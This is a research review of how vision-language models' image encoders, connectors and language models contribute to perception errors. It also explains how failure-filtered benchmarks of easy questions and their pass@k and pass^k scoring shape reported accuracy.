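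In another version, the researchers gave the language model both sets of converted patches, arranged in their original spatial order. LLaVA-1.5's score rose from 24.7% to 31.3% (37 pairs to 47), but its accuracy on questions about text in photographs fell from 61.3% to 58.7%. The extra patches alone probably don't explain the gain, because the original LLaVA's score rose only from 5.5% to 6.0% when the researchers used larger pictures to give it more than twice as many CLIP patches.

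MMVP favours DINOv2, because the researchers kept only pairs that DINOv2 could distinguish. They also tested MAE, an encoder trained to fill in hidden parts of pictures, which is a useful check because MAE played no part in choosing the pairs. At a lower resolution, adding MAE raised LLaVA-1.5's score to 27.3%, close to the 28.0% with DINOv2. MAE's gain over LLaVA-1.5 alone is only about four pairs, so this is weak support.

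These results suggest that CLIP's features limited the models on some questions, but *Eyes Wide Shut?* doesn't show that the features lacked the information needed to answer them. CLIP's patch features may have contained that information, as they did for Li, Koh and Du's photographs.

### Models that do worse than their own encoders

*Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) found many errors that missing detail in the encoder can't explain. It compared four models, each a frozen encoder connected to the language model Vicuna, with direct readings of their encoders' features.

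In one task, the model sees a picture with a marked point and must choose the corresponding point from four in a second picture, labelled A to D. For the direct reading, the group compared the patch features at the marked point with those at the four labelled points and chose the most similar. Only the depth task needed a trained component. The group also asked the complete model every question with a blank image.

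Each cell below gives the accuracy of the direct reading, the complete model and the model with a blank image.

| Task | Chance | CLIP | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same point in two views of a scene | 25% | 53.2 / 18.1 / 24.5 | 81.9 / 17.0 / 25.1 |
| Same part of two similar objects | 25% | 38.4 / 29.7 / 29.8 | 53.6 / 22.5 / 29.8 |
| Parts with the same function | 25% | 29.5 / 17.1 / 14.9 | 41.1 / 15.5 / 15.4 |
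| Which object is closer | 50% | 85.2 / 62.3 / 61.8 | 88.7 / 65.3 / 59.7 |
| Matching art styles | 50% | 76.1 / 53.8 / 43.9 | 67.5 / 53.0 / 44.6 |
| Odd object out | 25–33% | 50.3 / 32.8 / 30.7 | 59.8 / 31.5 / 31.1 |

The direct reading did better than the complete models every time, often by a wide margin. The complete models mostly did little better with the real picture than with a blank one. DINOv2 had the best features on five of the six tasks, but the model built on it wasn't the best of the four on any task. Ranking encoders by the complete models' answers would have hidden DINOv2's strengths.

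To find the point of failure, the group used probes on four of the tasks and found that the useful information generally survived the connector and most of the language model's layers. Learned additions to the prompt helped little. On most tasks, training the language model improved accuracy more than training the encoder or the connector did.

Training the language model also reduced its habit of favouring certain letters. The group measured this habit by the total variation distance between the model's answers and the correct ones:

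$$TV=\frac12\sum_a |p(a)-q(a)|$$

Here p(a) is how often the model chooses option a, and q(a) is how often a is correct. If four options are correct equally often, a model that always chooses A has a distance of 0.75 between p and q. On the task of matching points between two views, the distance was 0.49 for the original model and 0.50 after training the encoder, but 0.12 after training the language model.

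The comparison is somewhat unfair to the complete models, because the direct reading receives the exact positions of the points, while a complete model has to find them, read their labels and compare two pictures. DINOv2 is poor at reading text, so a model built on it may have had trouble telling which point was B. Some of the gap could therefore come from the marks on the pictures. Fu and colleagues also chose tasks that suit direct readings, and they note that people still outperform encoders at judging three-dimensional shapes.

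Later work supports the view that models often fail to use the visual information they receive. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) reports that retraining part of a few attention heads recovered 25 to 28 percentage points on matching object parts. In *VLMs Need Words* (2026), the gap between a model's features and its answers was much larger for things without names, which suggests models rely on turning visual details into words.

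In *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, Zou and Marttinen (2026) studied pictures, including real photographs, in which an object's size or height in the frame misleads about its distance. Models often followed the misleading cue, but a probe could recover the correct depth order from their features even when they answered wrongly. Strengthening this signal inside the model corrected some answers without retraining. This is more convincing evidence than the probe alone because it shows that the model can use the information.

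MMVP and Fu and colleagues reached different conclusions partly because MMVP starts from details that CLIP's embedding misses, while Fu and colleagues chose tasks that encoders do well. The two conclusions can both be true, since an encoder can lose one detail while the language model ignores another.

### Swapping encoders and language models

Swapping a component shows its effect on the final answer, which a probe can't do. But an encoder swap always changes the connector as well, because a connector trained for one encoder doesn't fit another. If S is the complete model's score and L is its language model, the comparison is

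$$S(E_2,P_2,L)-S(E_1,P_1,L)$$

The difference reflects both the encoder and how well its connector was trained.

In *Mordal*, He, Jang and Chowdhury (2025) paired each of seven encoders with each of seven language models and trained all 49 combinations on the same data. They examined four encoders and four language models more closely on AI2D, which contains questions about science diagrams, and VizWiz, which contains questions that blind people asked about photographs they had taken. The table gives AI2D and then VizWiz scores for three of the encoders.

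| Language model | CLIP | SigLIP | DFN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 54.8 / 41.2 | 53.0 / 44.8 | 52.7 / 34.4 |
| Mistral | 50.9 / 45.1 | 50.5 / 46.9 | 51.8 / 35.6 |
| Qwen2 | 61.2 / 43.3 | 65.2 / 44.6 | 64.1 / 38.9 |
| Llama 3 | 58.2 / 37.9 | 60.1 / 38.1 | 58.8 / 35.2 |

On AI2D, the choice of language model accounts for about 95% of the variation among these 12 scores, and the choice of encoder for less than 1%. Science questions often depend on knowledge that a language model already has. On VizWiz, the encoder accounts for about 60% and the language model for 27%. The rest depends on how well particular pairs work together.

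The encoder matters on VizWiz mainly because DFN scores low; CLIP and SigLIP differ by only 1.7 points on average. DFN is the best of the three at classifying ImageNet, according to the figures in *Eyes Wide Shut?*, but the worst on VizWiz. Other encoders could give quite different percentages. With Vicuna, for example, a fourth encoder, InternViT, scored only 30.7 on VizWiz.

Encoders like these differ in size, training data and resolution, so swapping them can't show which difference matters. In *Data or Language Supervision*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) removed most of these differences by training a CLIP encoder and a DINO encoder with the same architecture on the same 10 million images for the same number of passes. Only CLIP received the captions. They then built a LLaVA-1.5 model on each encoder.

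| Test | CLIP | DINO |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, linear probe | 65.8% | 66.4% |
| General questions | 46.2% | 46.0% |
| Reasoning | 41.2% | 41.5% |
| Documents and charts | 33.2% | 33.1% |
| Reading text in images | 47.5% | 40.0% |

The two encoders were almost equal on ImageNet and on most kinds of question, but CLIP led by 7.5 points at reading text. This is good evidence that an encoder's training can affect question answering in a way that ImageNet accuracy doesn't reflect. The result also fits DINOv2's poor text reading in the study of 70 encoders. The small difference on documents and charts is surprising, since these contain text too, but both encoders used images only 224 pixels wide, which may have been too small for either to read a page.

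### A stronger encoder can look worse

The conclusion drawn from swapping image encoders can depend on the connector. In *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models*, Ghosh, Zhang and Schmidt (2026) replaced CLIP with the larger DFN encoder in LLaVA-style models. Some of the models first went through pretraining that updated only the connector, using captioned images, while others went straight to training on questions and instructions.

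| Training | Change in general VQA | Change in fine-grained recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Without connector pretraining | −2.5 points | +2.8 points |
| With connector pretraining | +1.2 points | +4.5 points |

The fine-grained tests required models to distinguish similar categories, such as flower species. The changes in general VQA scores were small, but the scores fell in all four comparisons without pretraining and rose in all five with it. Someone who skipped pretraining could have concluded that DFN was a worse encoder for general questions. An undertrained connector may also have contributed to DFN's low VizWiz scores in *Mordal*, though He and colleagues did not test this.

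Replacing Vicuna with Qwen2 raised scores on both general VQA and fine-grained recognition by about 7.5 points. A better language model can therefore improve recognition even when the encoder stays the same. Training the language model as well as the connector during pretraining added another 5.5 points to recognition, with almost no effect on general VQA.

Ghosh and colleagues also compared released models with their encoders. Molmo, which uses CLIP, recognized 68.4% of the fine-grained categories when choosing from five options, while CLIP recognized 86.7%. Such a large gap is not inevitable, since Qwen2-VL was only 4.6 points behind its DFN encoder. Its developers trained it on far more data, which Ghosh and colleagues think explains most of its advantage over their own models.

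The language model can also make up for weak visual features. Takishita, Gala and Mohamed (2025), in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, found that when an encoder's patch features carry less information about their surroundings, the language model can largely restore performance. A correct answer therefore doesn't show that the encoder's features were strong.

### Few of the pictures were natural adversarial examples

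MMVP comes closest to using natural adversarial images, but its filter looked for similar embeddings, not wrong answers.

The other main experiments used ordinary benchmarks. Fu and colleagues used existing tests of matching, depth, style and shape. Liu and colleagues used 20 VQA datasets, and Ghosh and colleagues used standard tests of recognition and general VQA. For the recognition tests, they used a CLIP model to choose difficult wrong options, but they did not select difficult pictures.

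VizWiz is also an ordinary benchmark, although many of its photographs are blurred or badly framed. The encoder mattered more on VizWiz than on science diagrams, which would be consistent with poor photographs being harder to encode. This is only weak evidence, because the comparison covers just two datasets and their questions are very different. None of these experiments shows how often the encoder causes wrong answers about images like those in ImageNet-A.

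### What outsiders can learn about closed models

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't release the weights of their strongest models. Outside researchers can send a picture and a question and read the reply, but they can't inspect the features or replace a component, so they can run only one of the four experiments, the one that removes the image.

*A Dataset and Benchmark for End-of-Life Desktop Disassembly* (2026) tests GPT-6 Astra without images on questions about planning how to take a computer apart. The test also removes the record of earlier actions, so a lower score would not be due to the missing images alone.

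Suppose a closed model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly with the pictures and 40 without them. The pictures must have helped with at least 20 questions. But the scores don't show why the model got 40 questions wrong with the pictures. They could be the same whether the encoder lost the details, the connector dropped them, or the language model failed to use them.

The score without images can also be misleading, because a model may write as if it had a picture. *A Heart Means Recursion* (2026) cites work in which models described images that were absent. Supplying a blank image keeps the question from being obviously incomplete, but a blank image is unlike the pictures a model usually receives. The test measures what a model does without the image, which may differ from how much it relies on the question's wording when a real picture is present.

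Researchers can learn a little more by editing the picture so that the correct answer changes. In *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026), many models kept their old answers when researchers edited classic visual illusions this way. The models may have recalled the famous illusion instead of using the altered picture, but an encoder that missed the alteration would produce the same result. The paper lists both explanations among the possible causes.

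Cropping a picture to enlarge the relevant part has a similar limit. If the answer becomes correct, the detail may have been too small for the encoder. But the crop also removes the rest of the scene, so the language model may have found the detail only because there were fewer distractions. The developers could tell which explanation is right by probing the encoder's features for the detail in both pictures.

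## Tests of current models on questions people find easy

Outside researchers can't probe the encoders of the strongest closed models, but they can measure how often those models get easy questions wrong. Three groups published such tests in October and November 2026.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured whether models answer simple questions correctly every time. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) asked about details visible in a picture, such as which way a fox is looking. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) asked about things that people infer from a picture or video, such as whether a vehicle would fit between two parked cars. All three tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

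| Test | Questions | People | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's First Exam | 544 (316 with images) | 90.8% on one attempt, for a quarter of the questions | 96.8% on one attempt |
| HumanSightBench | 2,876, all with images | No overall score | 65.6% if any of three attempts counts |
| Humanity's Sixth Sense | 522 (288 images, 234 videos) | 93.1% on one attempt | 53.6% on one attempt |

GPT-6 Astra's scores differ so much partly because the groups selected their questions in different ways.

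### How the groups chose their questions

Kelly and colleagues began with elementary model mistakes that people had shared on social media. They sorted these into 23 skills, such as counting objects and reading charts, and wrote new questions for each. They kept a question only if at least one of five older models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, got it wrong at least once in four attempts. The question also had to be simple, require no expertise and be one that people would be surprised to see a leading model get wrong. For example, one question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

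The group then wrote variants of each original question, or seed, that test the same skill with different details. For example, one seed asks for the colour of the second letter of every word in a sentence, and a variant asks about the third letters on a neon sign. At least one model also had to fail each variant. The final test has 136 families, each made up of a seed and three variants.

The group started with 315 families and dropped 64 because fewer than three out of four people had solved the seed. It then dropped 115 of the remaining 251 for problems such as ambiguous pictures and wrong reference answers. Gemini generated most of the pictures in the final test, which also includes diagrams, screenshots and photographs, so a low score doesn't necessarily reflect trouble with natural images.

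Su and colleagues collected pictures from the web and applied five checks to the questions about them. Each question had to be clear, have only one right answer and depend only on what the picture shows. Three adults who had not written the question had to answer it correctly within 60 seconds. Finally, Su's group removed or rewrote questions that a reader could answer without the picture.

The group then removed questions that were too easy for models, but it does not name the models or give the threshold. About 71% of the remaining questions concern text, shapes or charts. Some of the pictures are puzzles, such as a panda hidden in zigzag stripes.

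Guo and colleagues took photographs, paintings and video clips from public archives such as Wikimedia Commons. Annotators wrote 3,466 questions, of which 522 passed three rounds of review. Reviewers rejected questions with disputed answers and questions that could be answered by enlarging the picture. The group does not report selecting questions because models had answered them incorrectly.

Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) announces a test the company built with Scale AI and gives six example questions. One asks whether two more white books would fit on a library shelf, and another asks which way the wind is blowing a flag. GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 gave the same wrong answer to each of the six on all three attempts.

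### Scoring repeated attempts

Kelly and colleagues ran each model six times on every prompt. If a model gets c out of n attempts right, two measures describe its performance over k attempts:

$$\text{pass@}k=1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}},\qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k=\frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is right, and pass^k is the chance that all k are right. Both equal c/n when k is 1.

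Suppose a model gets three of its six attempts correct. Any four attempts include at least one correct answer, so pass@4 is 100%, but no four are all correct, so pass^4 is 0%. If the model gets five correct, pass^4 is 5/15, or 33%.

For a family f with four prompts, numbered j = 1 to 4, the measures become

$$\text{family pass@}k=1-\prod_{j=1}^{4}\big(1-\text{pass@}k(f,j)\big),\qquad \text{family pass}^{\wedge}k=\prod_{j=1}^{4}\text{pass}^{\wedge}k(f,j)$$

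Family pass^4 is the chance that a model gets all 16 attempts right, four on each of four prompts. It is stricter than the group accuracy used in paired-image tests, which requires only four right answers.

Family pass@4 is a very lenient measure: the chance that at least one of the 16 attempts is right. A model that always fails three of the four prompts but always solves the fourth scores 100%. The best models score 100%, and Kelly and colleagues conclude that these models rarely lack the underlying ability. The score is weak evidence for that conclusion, because solving one prompt in a family doesn't show that a model can solve the other three.

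Su and colleagues use pass@3 with exactly three attempts, so a question counts as solved even if two of the three answers are wrong. Guo and colleagues use pass@1, averaged over three attempts.

Language models marked the answers in all three tests. Kelly and colleagues used a second model to check the answers marked wrong, and it flagged about 3% of them as possibly right. Guo and colleagues compared three models as markers. Their marks matched on 95% of answers and put the tested models in the same order. Su and colleagues do not report a manual check of their marking.

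### Why GPT-6.2 Astra gets 92.4% over 16 attempts

The table shows six of the 18 models in the First Exam's main comparison. The last column covers only the 51 families in the vision category, which includes counting, colours, arrows, charts and text in images.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 | Family pass^4 | Family pass^4, vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% | 90.2% |
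| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% | 77.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 98.0% | 94.9% | 83.4% | 73.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% | 62.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% | 51.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 85.4% | 60.9% | 25.6% | 21.3% |

If GPT-6.2 Astra had an independent 97.8% chance of being right on every attempt, its chance of getting 16 in a row right would be

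$$0.978^{16}\approx 0.70$$

GPT-6.2 Astra's actual family pass^4 is 92.4%, because its failures are concentrated in a few prompts. A model that got 12 of the 544 prompts wrong every time and the rest right every time would also fail 2.2% of its attempts. But it would fail at most 12 of the 136 families, so its family pass^4 would be at least 91.2%.

GPT-6.2 Astra's results are close to this. It gave about 73 wrong answers in 3,264 attempts. Its pass@4 of 97.9% implies that there were about 11 prompts it almost never solved, which would account for roughly 66 of those errors. It answered most of the remaining prompts correctly on every attempt.

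The same pattern appears in its pass^4 for single prompts, which would be 0.978<sup>4</sup>, or 91.5%, if errors were independent, but is actually 97.5%. Four prompts at 97.5% would give a family score of 90.4% if failures on different prompts were unrelated. The actual family score is two points higher because some failed prompts share a family, and two failures in the same family count only once.

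GPT-6.2 Astra usually gets a given question right every time or wrong every time, so repeating questions adds little information about it. Weaker models are less consistent. GPT-6 Luna solves 85.4% of prompts at least once in four attempts but only 60.9% in all four.

Different models often fail the same prompt. In one family of four spatial reasoning prompts, 15 of the 18 models failed the same one, with 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts. The other three prompts produced only 11 failures across all the models. The difficulty apparently came from something specific to that prompt, not from the skill that all four test.

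Family pass^4 can also fall for reasons unrelated to vision. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer on 1.6% of its attempts, which lowered its score by 4.4 points.

### Results on HumanSightBench and Humanity's Sixth Sense

GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score of the eight models on HumanSightBench, at 65.6%, followed by Alibaba's Qwen-3.8-Max at 63.9%. The lowest was the open model GLM-4.6V, at 24.0%. GPT-6 Astra's results varied widely between skills:

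| Skill | Questions | GPT-6 Astra, pass@3 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing shapes | 247 | 89.9% |
| Tracing lines | 25 | 84.0% |
| Mirror images | 64 | 79.7% |
| Reading charts | 475 | 78.7% |
| Recognizing characters | 484 | 53.9% |
| Reading text content | 137 | 45.3% |
| Counting | 131 | 27.5% |

No model scored above 27.5% on counting, although some of these questions may not be easy for people. One involves counting the rings in a picture that have exactly the same colour as a marked ring. The correct answer is 106, and GPT-6 Astra answered 56, 78 and 121. To finish within 60 seconds, a person would have to count nearly two matching rings per second while comparing their colours with those of the other rings.

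Another question requires reading the text in a speech bubble, which is "cirto". GPT-6 Astra and three other models answered "Grito", Spanish for "shout", on every attempt. Su and colleagues suggest that the models replaced the written letters with the expected word. This would be the effect of a language prior, though a model that misread the first letters could give the same answer.

The reviewers could zoom in on the original images, while some models, including Qwen-3.8-Max, received resized copies. GPT-6 Astra received the images at their original resolution.

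GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6% on Humanity's Sixth Sense, the best of the 25 models in the paper, while people scored 93.1%. On images alone, the model scored 55.6% and people scored 94.1%. Scale Labs' public ranking also includes Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which is first with 55.4%. The margins of error are about four points, so the two models are practically tied. Neither source gives a score for GPT-6.2 Astra.

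Without the pictures and videos, GPT-6 Astra scored 6.6%, so its correct answers mostly depended on them. However, the instructions for this control told the model not to guess if it lacked information. A model that always guessed would probably have scored higher.

Some of the reference answers are also disputable. One question asks what caused a pile of debris, and the reference answer is that the picture doesn't show the cause. GPT-6 Astra was marked wrong for answering that an earthquake was likely, although the test is meant to reward inferences about earlier events.

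### What the models got wrong

Kelly and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2 examine the wrong answers along with the prompts, reference answers and images. It classified 73% of the wrong answers as errors of visual perception. Mistakes about position, direction or path made up 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounted objects made up 23%. Gemini 4 Carbon classified 72% of the same wrong answers as perceptual errors.

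The models do worse on questions with images. The nine best models had family pass^4 scores of 83% to 97% on text-only families and 64% to 89% on families with images. Because 58% of the prompts include images, visual errors would be common even if image and text questions were equally difficult.

In 40% of the cases where a model failed a prompt, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. About 16% of all failures involved an object partly hidden or overlapped by another, such as keys bunched on a ring.

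Guo and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 classify 8,573 wrong answers to their questions. It attributed 53% to misreading something visible, 41% to missing something implied and 5% to faulty reasoning. For questions about still images, it attributed 66% to misreading. These labels are less reliable than those for the First Exam because Claude received only the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, not the picture.

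A perceptual error is not necessarily an encoder error, and neither group probed the models to find out which component failed.

### Whether more reasoning or tools help

Current models can write out reasoning before they answer, and users can choose how much. Kelly and colleagues compared low reasoning effort with the highest setting they tested. The table shows family pass^4 at low effort, then at high effort. The first category includes arithmetic, sorting and following exact instructions.

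| Model | Maths and rule-following | Vision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 57.2% → 98.3% | 83.7% → 90.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 57.2% → 96.0% | 84.3% → 81.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 55.1% → 97.5% | 66.8% → 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 77.7% → 83.3% | 58.3% → 62.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43.9% → 85.3% | 35.9% → 55.7% |

Extra reasoning usually helped much less with vision, although Claude Sonnet 5.5 gained almost 20 points. On average across the 18 models, extra reasoning raised scores by 1.9 points for counting objects and 28.5 points for following instructions about content or format.

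Some reasoning may still help with vision. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 14.9% on vision with no reasoning, 30.5% with a little and 29.2% with a lot. One possible explanation for the small gains is that reasoning lets a model check its calculations but gives it no new information about the picture.

Reasoning helped more on Humanity's Sixth Sense, where the questions require inference as well as recognition. GPT-6 Astra scored 7.8 to 15.5 points higher in each of the test's four areas at the highest reasoning setting than at the lowest. But its score stayed at 22% on questions about what a person or object in the scene could reach.

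Guo and colleagues also let models use software to crop, enlarge and measure the pictures and extract more video frames. On 388 of the tasks, Claude Opus 5 improved from 30.8% to 51.3% and GPT-6 Astra from 54.4% to 59.3%.

Tools did not help models judge depth. Across four combinations of model and software, models mistook objects that overlap in the picture for objects aligned in space 102 times without tools and 101 times with them. In one picture, a light bulb hangs behind a man's head, and models were asked where it would land if it fell. Without tools, Claude Opus 5 correctly answered "behind him" on all three attempts. With tools, it drew a vertical line down the picture from the bulb, found that the line crossed the man's head, and answered that the bulb would hit him.

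### How the scores compare with people's

For the First Exam, four people answered each seed once, using only pen and paper or a plain notepad. They were right 80.3% of the time on the 315 original seeds and 90.8% on the 136 that the group kept. The second figure probably overestimates how well new people would do, because the group used the same answers to choose the seeds and to calculate the score.

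GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 97.8% on one attempt is higher than both. The comparison is inexact because people answered only the seeds, while the model also answered the variants. The seeds and variants were about equally difficult for models, but nobody measured whether this was also true for people.

People's errors were often slips. For example, three of the four people asked to list the capital letters in a sentence left one out or added one. A reviewer attributed all 50 wrong answers on the final seeds to human error, not to unclear questions.

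People and models also tend to find different questions difficult. Across the original seeds, people were most accurate on vision (84%) and least accurate on maths and rule-following (76%). On the final seeds, the 18 models averaged 83% on vision and 98% on maths and rule-following. The two sets of seeds differ, so only the order of the categories is comparable. A model can therefore score higher than people overall even if it does worse on vision.

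No one measured whether people answer consistently over repeated attempts, so there is no human figure to compare with GPT-6.2 Astra's 92.4% over 16 attempts. Raising the human score of 90.8% to the 16th power gives about 21%, but this assumes independent errors, which gave a misleading 70% for GPT-6.2 Astra. All four people solved the same 63% of the final seeds, but this measures agreement between people, not whether one person would be right four times.

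HumanSightBench has no overall human score. Three people had to answer each question correctly, but other people could still get it wrong. A question that each person had an independent 90% chance of answering correctly would pass this check 73% of the time. The difference between GPT-6 Astra's 65.6% and a perfect score therefore doesn't measure the gap between the model and people.

Humanity's Sixth Sense provides the clearest comparison, because 20 annotators answered the same questions as the models, also in free form. Their 93.1% accuracy corresponds to 486 correct answers out of 522, or one answer per question, so this test doesn't measure human consistency either. Even when the annotators said they were unsure, they were right 85.7% of the time. The gap of nearly 40 points is far too large to be due to chance. But for questions about what people in a scene think or feel, Guo and colleagues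 treat the scores as measuring agreement with their annotators, whose judgements other people might not share.

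## How selecting for failure affects the score, and what remains unmeasured

GPT-6 Astra got 96.8% of Humanity's First Exam right on one attempt, but it solved only 65.6% of HumanSightBench with three attempts at each question. Both tests use questions that people found easy, and both exclude questions that models answered too reliably. Excluding such questions can change a score by tens of points without any change in the model.

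### What filtering does to two equally good models

Suppose models A and B each fail 10% of 1,000 questions, and B's failures are unrelated to A's. A researcher runs A once and keeps the 100 questions it got wrong. B fails about ten of these, so it still scores about 90%.

A's score on the filtered test depends on why it failed those 100 questions. If it gets them wrong every time, it scores 0%. If it had the same 10% chance of failing each question in the original test, the 100 failures were random, and it scores about 90% when it answers them again, so the filtered test is no harder than the original.

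Most models fall somewhere in between. If q is A's chance of failing a question, and a bar means the average over all 1,000 questions, A's expected score on a new attempt is

$$1-\frac{\overline{q^2}}{\bar q}$$

Suppose A always fails 50 of the questions and has a 5.3% chance of failing each of the others. It still fails about 100 questions in one run, but it scores about 47% when it answers those 100 again.

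Current models make both kinds of error. Family pass^4 requires 16 right answers out of 16. On the First Exam, Kelly and colleagues found that, on average, about half of the shortfall in this score came from prompts a model failed on all six attempts, and the rest came from prompts it failed only sometimes.

B's errors are also probably correlated with A's. If B fails 60 of the 100 questions that A failed, it scores 40% on the filtered test, even though it is as good as A on the full set. In the First Exam, at least two models failed something in 122 of the 136 families, and in 83 of those, one prompt accounted for at least half of the failed attempts. ImageNet-A is a more extreme case, since a newly trained ResNet-50 scored 2.17% on it.

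### Effects on rankings

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured these effects on four English text datasets. They filtered each dataset with 18 language models in turn, using AFLite, a method that trains many simple classifiers on a model's features and drops the examples that most of them get right.

On MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. Filtering the data with the strongest model reduced every score to 45% or below, while guessing would give about 33%. Models built from the same pretrained network as the filter usually fell several places in the ranking, and none rose. The order of the other models also changed with the choice of filter, partly because scores so close to chance differ mostly by luck.

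Stronger filters also kept more examples on which human annotators had disagreed, so comparisons between models depended on the most disputed labels. These effects may differ in size for images, but missing labels in retrieval tests would cause a similar problem.

Many newer tests use a panel of models to filter questions. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, shows that a panel member's own vote can't raise its score. Suppose a panel has four models and the researchers keep a question if fewer than two of them answer it correctly. Model A's vote matters only when exactly one of the other three is right. The researchers then keep the question if A is wrong and drop it if A is right, so A's vote can only add questions that A failed.

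The proof assumes the researchers score the same answers that decided the vote. On BigCodeBench, a programming test, Li found that panel members were still at a disadvantage when they answered in a different prompt format. Drawing half the panel from one line of models also slightly disadvantaged other models in that line, which hadn't voted.

When questions are selected because a model failed them in one unlucky attempt, its score on them tends to rise when it tries again. Selecting the best model from a leaderboard has the opposite effect. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) explains that sorting a leaderboard selects for luck as well as ability, so the leader's score tends to be a little too high.

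### Why GPT-6 Astra's two scores differ so much

The First Exam's filter was mild. Kelly and colleagues ran five models four times on each original question and kept it if any of the 20 attempts failed. If every attempt had an independent 98% chance of success, the share of questions that qualified would be

$$1-0.98^{20}\approx 0.33$$

A third of the questions would be included because of an occasional mistake, even though the models would still answer them correctly 98% of the time. For the variants, the group added two models, which raises the number of attempts to 28 and the share of questions included this way to 43%.

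The panel's scores fit this explanation. GPT-5.5 was on the panel and still gets 84.5% of the final prompts right on one attempt, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gets 83.6%. GPT-6 Astra was not on the panel because it came out after the group had finished collecting questions. However, the group later used answers from the tested models when checking quality and choosing which variants to drop.

HumanSightBench may have used a much stronger filter, but Su and colleagues report neither its threshold nor the number of questions it removed. A strong filter could lower a model's score considerably. Suppose a model answers 97% of 10,000 easy questions correctly and fails the other 300. Researchers then remove 9,100 questions that other models find easy, all of which this model answered correctly. It still fails 300 of the remaining 900, so its score falls to 67%.

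Going back from 67% to 97% requires two figures that test papers often leave out:

$$A_{\text{all}}=(1-W)\,A_{\text{kept}}+W\,A_{\text{removed}}$$

Here W is the share of questions removed, and each A is the accuracy on the corresponding group of questions. Li uses the same arithmetic for the difference between two models. In the example, W is 0.91 and accuracy on the removed questions is 100%, but both values are unknown for HumanSightBench.

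Filtering also raises the share of questions with wrong reference answers. If 100 of the 10,000 questions had such errors, a model that answered them correctly would be marked wrong, so the filter would tend to keep them. Their share would grow from 1% to 11%. Before Su and colleagues added GPT-6 Astra to their results, all eight models had failed 461 of the 2,876 questions on all three attempts. The group sees these shared failures as evidence that the models have limits in common. This is reasonable because three people had agreed on every answer, but these questions are also the ones most worth rechecking.

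The filter probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Su's group chose many questions about text, charts and counting, while 42% of the First Exam's prompts have no image. But leaving out those text-only prompts doesn't close the gap. On the First Exam's vision families, GPT-6 Astra has a 73.9% chance of getting 16 attempts right, higher than its 65.6% on HumanSightBench, where one right answer in three attempts is enough. The gap is wider for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scores 87.2% on the First Exam and 37.2% on HumanSightBench.

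Neither score measures how often GPT-6 Astra fails on easy questions. Both groups say they selected questions to expose weaknesses, and Su and colleagues warn against reading their scores as everyday error rates.

### The case for filtering

Filtering finds errors with little human work. If a model fails one easy question in a thousand, researchers need about 100,000 questions to collect 100 failures. A program can do most of that search, so people need to check only the answers that look wrong.

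Filtering also keeps a test informative. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, explain that a few thousand questions are typically enough to detect an improvement in accuracy from 80% to 81%. Detecting one from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many, even though both improvements remove 5% of a model's errors. A test of easy, unfiltered questions would therefore have to be very large to separate the best current models.

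Bowman and Dahl nevertheless oppose building benchmarks by filtering. Filtering removes questions that test skills the filtering model has already mastered, so later models could lose those skills without anyone noticing. It also rewards a new model for making different errors, even if it doesn't make fewer. In the example of two equal models with fixed errors, B beats A by 90 points only because nobody filtered the questions with B. Bowman and Dahl prefer larger or harder tests with carefully checked labels.

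Their objection is strongest when researchers use a filtered test to rank models. It matters less to a developer looking for faults to fix, because a confirmed failure is useful however someone found it.

### AdvScore

A filtered test can also go out of date as models improve. Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, proposed a measure called AdvScore to check whether a test's questions are still easier for people than for models. It requires answers from many people and models, to which the group fits a formula from educational testing:

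$$p_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\gamma_j(\beta_i-\theta_j)}}$$

This is the chance that person or model i answers question j correctly. β is skill, θ is the question's difficulty, and γ is how sharply the question separates stronger from weaker answerers. The score for a question is

$$\text{AdvScore}_j=\frac{\mu_j}{1+\delta_j}\,(1+\kappa_j)$$

The main term, μ, is the chance that above-average people answer correctly minus the chance that above-average models do. δ measures how much the most skilled people differ in their chances, and it lowers the score of ambiguous questions. κ runs from 0 to 1 and raises the score of questions that reveal a lot about skill. If people have a 90% chance and models 60%, with δ at 0.1 and κ at 0.5, the score is 0.41. A negative score means that the models are more likely than the people to answer correctly.

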